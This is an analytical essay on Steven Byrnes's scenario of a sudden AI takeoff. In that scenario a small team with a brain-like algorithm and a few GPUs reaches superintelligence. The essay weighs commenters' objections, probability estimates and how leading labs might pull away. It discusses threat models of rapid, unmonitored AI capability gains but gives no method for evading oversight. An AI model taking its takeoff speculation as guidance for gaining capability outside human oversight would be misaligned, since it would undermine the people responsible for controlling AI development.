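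Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. The cortex, its folded outer layer, consists of roughly 100 million similar units. He thinks it runs more or less one learning algorithm, which has to be simple enough for our fairly small genome to describe. Human brains also didn't have long to evolve after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet brains that evolved on the African savannah went on to invent farming, computers and rockets. Byrnes concludes that a powerful and fairly simple learning method exists that nobody has found yet.

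An obvious objection is that someone would have found such a valuable method by now. Byrnes admits that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but he gives examples of simple ideas that took surprisingly long to find, such as putting wheels on suitcases. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, has carried a million-dollar prize for years, and a proof could still be short.

He estimates that training the new AI to human level would take about 2 × 10^22 calculations, a thousandth of the number used to train GPT-4. Ten of Nvidia's H100 chips, each doing about 10^15 calculations a second, could finish the training in a little over three weeks. Tens of thousands of groups could afford this, so watching the largest data centres would be of little use.

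Byrnes also expects the last stage to need very little research, perhaps between zero and 30 years of one person's work. Language models quickly became useful by imitating what people write, but he thinks imitation keeps them near the level of existing human knowledge. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself, so it would look useless for a long time. He sees no reason for it to stop improving once it reached human level, since developers could give it more neurons, run it faster and make copies. He compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game-playing program, which needed much more work to become a good player than to go from good to superhuman.

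His scenario therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement. In his view, an AI good enough to redesign itself would already be dangerously capable. The growth equations and the estimates of *r* and *u* don't apply to his scenario. The measured lags between companies don't apply either, because nobody would see a reason to copy the method until it was nearly finished.

Some newer evidence fits his view of language models. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models played the same complicated board game repeatedly and showed little sign of learning from experience, something people do easily. Other evidence counts against the idea that AI can't go beyond what people already know. The same newsletter reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software flaws in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Claude Mythos Preview,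 apparently because AI was finding flaws that people had missed.

Even if language models have a ceiling, that wouldn't prove the rest of Byrnes's case, because the next method could be better and still need a large data centre and thousands of researchers.

### Why a better algorithm might still arrive gradually

The longest reply in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that an inefficient version of the new method would come before an efficient one. If the finished algorithm can train a superintelligence on one gaming computer, a version that needs a thousand times as much computing power should have worked on a large cluster more than a year earlier. The companies that own such clusters would then reach superintelligence first, and everyone would have some warning.

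The commenter also expects developers to combine an early version with language models or train it on human writing, which would make it useful sooner and its improvement more gradual. Byrnes answers that imitation would hinder learning. When a person hears something she doesn't understand, she asks what it means, and he thinks she would learn less if she automatically repeated it in similar situations. But developers could use human data in some other way, and they would have a strong commercial reason to try.

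The two sides also read the history of game-playing programs differently. According to the commenter, Go and chess programs took many years to progress from the level of ordinary players to that of the best. Even AlphaZero would need roughly 30 to 300 times as much computing power to go from a skilled human's level to a strongly superhuman one. A large company could find that much more computing power in an afternoon, but a team already using all its chips could not.

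Another commenter objects to Byrnes's argument on evolutionary grounds. Evolution works in small steps and keeps a change only if it is useful (or at least harmless) at the time, so the brain's algorithm probably consists of many parts that each helped on their own. Engineers who had found half of these parts should have an AI that was half as impressive, not one that did nothing. Byrnes replies that half a brain-like algorithm might work but still be worse than existing language models, in which case hardly anyone would notice it. This is his best answer, because the better language models become, the further a rival method can develop before it looks worth copying.

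The first commenter put the chance of the basement story at about 3%. In this story, a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips builds a system that goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. The estimate assumes that other groups haven't deliberately stopped making progress. The commenter called the figure unstable and said a proper forecast would be slightly higher, out of respect for people who disagree.

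The 3% estimate leaves out much of what Byrnes expects, so it is not the chance that he is right. His ten or so chips are well within the limit, but he allows up to two years for the takeoff, which may be too long to count. The same commenter puts the chance of a sudden jump worth at least two years of normal progress at about 10% before AI can fully automate AI research, and about 20% at any point before extremely powerful superintelligence. Such a jump could happen at a large company as well as in a basement.

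The commenter treats the huge investment in AI as mild evidence against the basement story. People who expected gradual progress predicted that AI would attract large investments before it became superintelligent, which doesn't follow from the basement story. The commenter thinks this should roughly halve the odds that the basement story is true. Someone who gave it a 50% chance would drop to 33%, while someone who gave it 95% would drop only to about 90%.

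### A small outsider or a rich leader

People often use "pulling away" to describe either a small outsider that starts behind and overtakes everybody, or a leading company that gets so far ahead that nobody can catch it. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had the second in mind when he wrote that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" (quoted by Whitfill and Wu).

Anthropic is the closest recent case of an outsider taking the lead. It was about three years old when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, but by then Amazon and Google had promised it billions of dollars. Newcomers can reach the front of the field, but none with few resources has done so since training became this expensive. Rising costs make it less likely each year unless the training method changes.

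A rich leader's advantages are much easier to explain. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data, which lead to better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this financial loop can accelerate progress even when AI's help with research isn't enough to do so by itself. The loop has not yet kept any company in the lead for long, partly because investors have financed several competitors at once.

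A strong research loop could change that quickly. If the leading company's progress became ten times as fast and its nearest rival reached the same stage seven weeks later, the leader would gain about 19 points on Epoch's index in those seven weeks. That is more than the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. The rival would then speed up too, but until then the leader would have an AI far better than anyone else's. A small outsider using the same methods would fall further behind.

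The outsider would need to have a method the leader didn't, as in Byrnes's scenario, and to finish before anyone else understood what it had found. If word got out a few months too early, the large companies could run the new algorithm on thousands of times as many chips.
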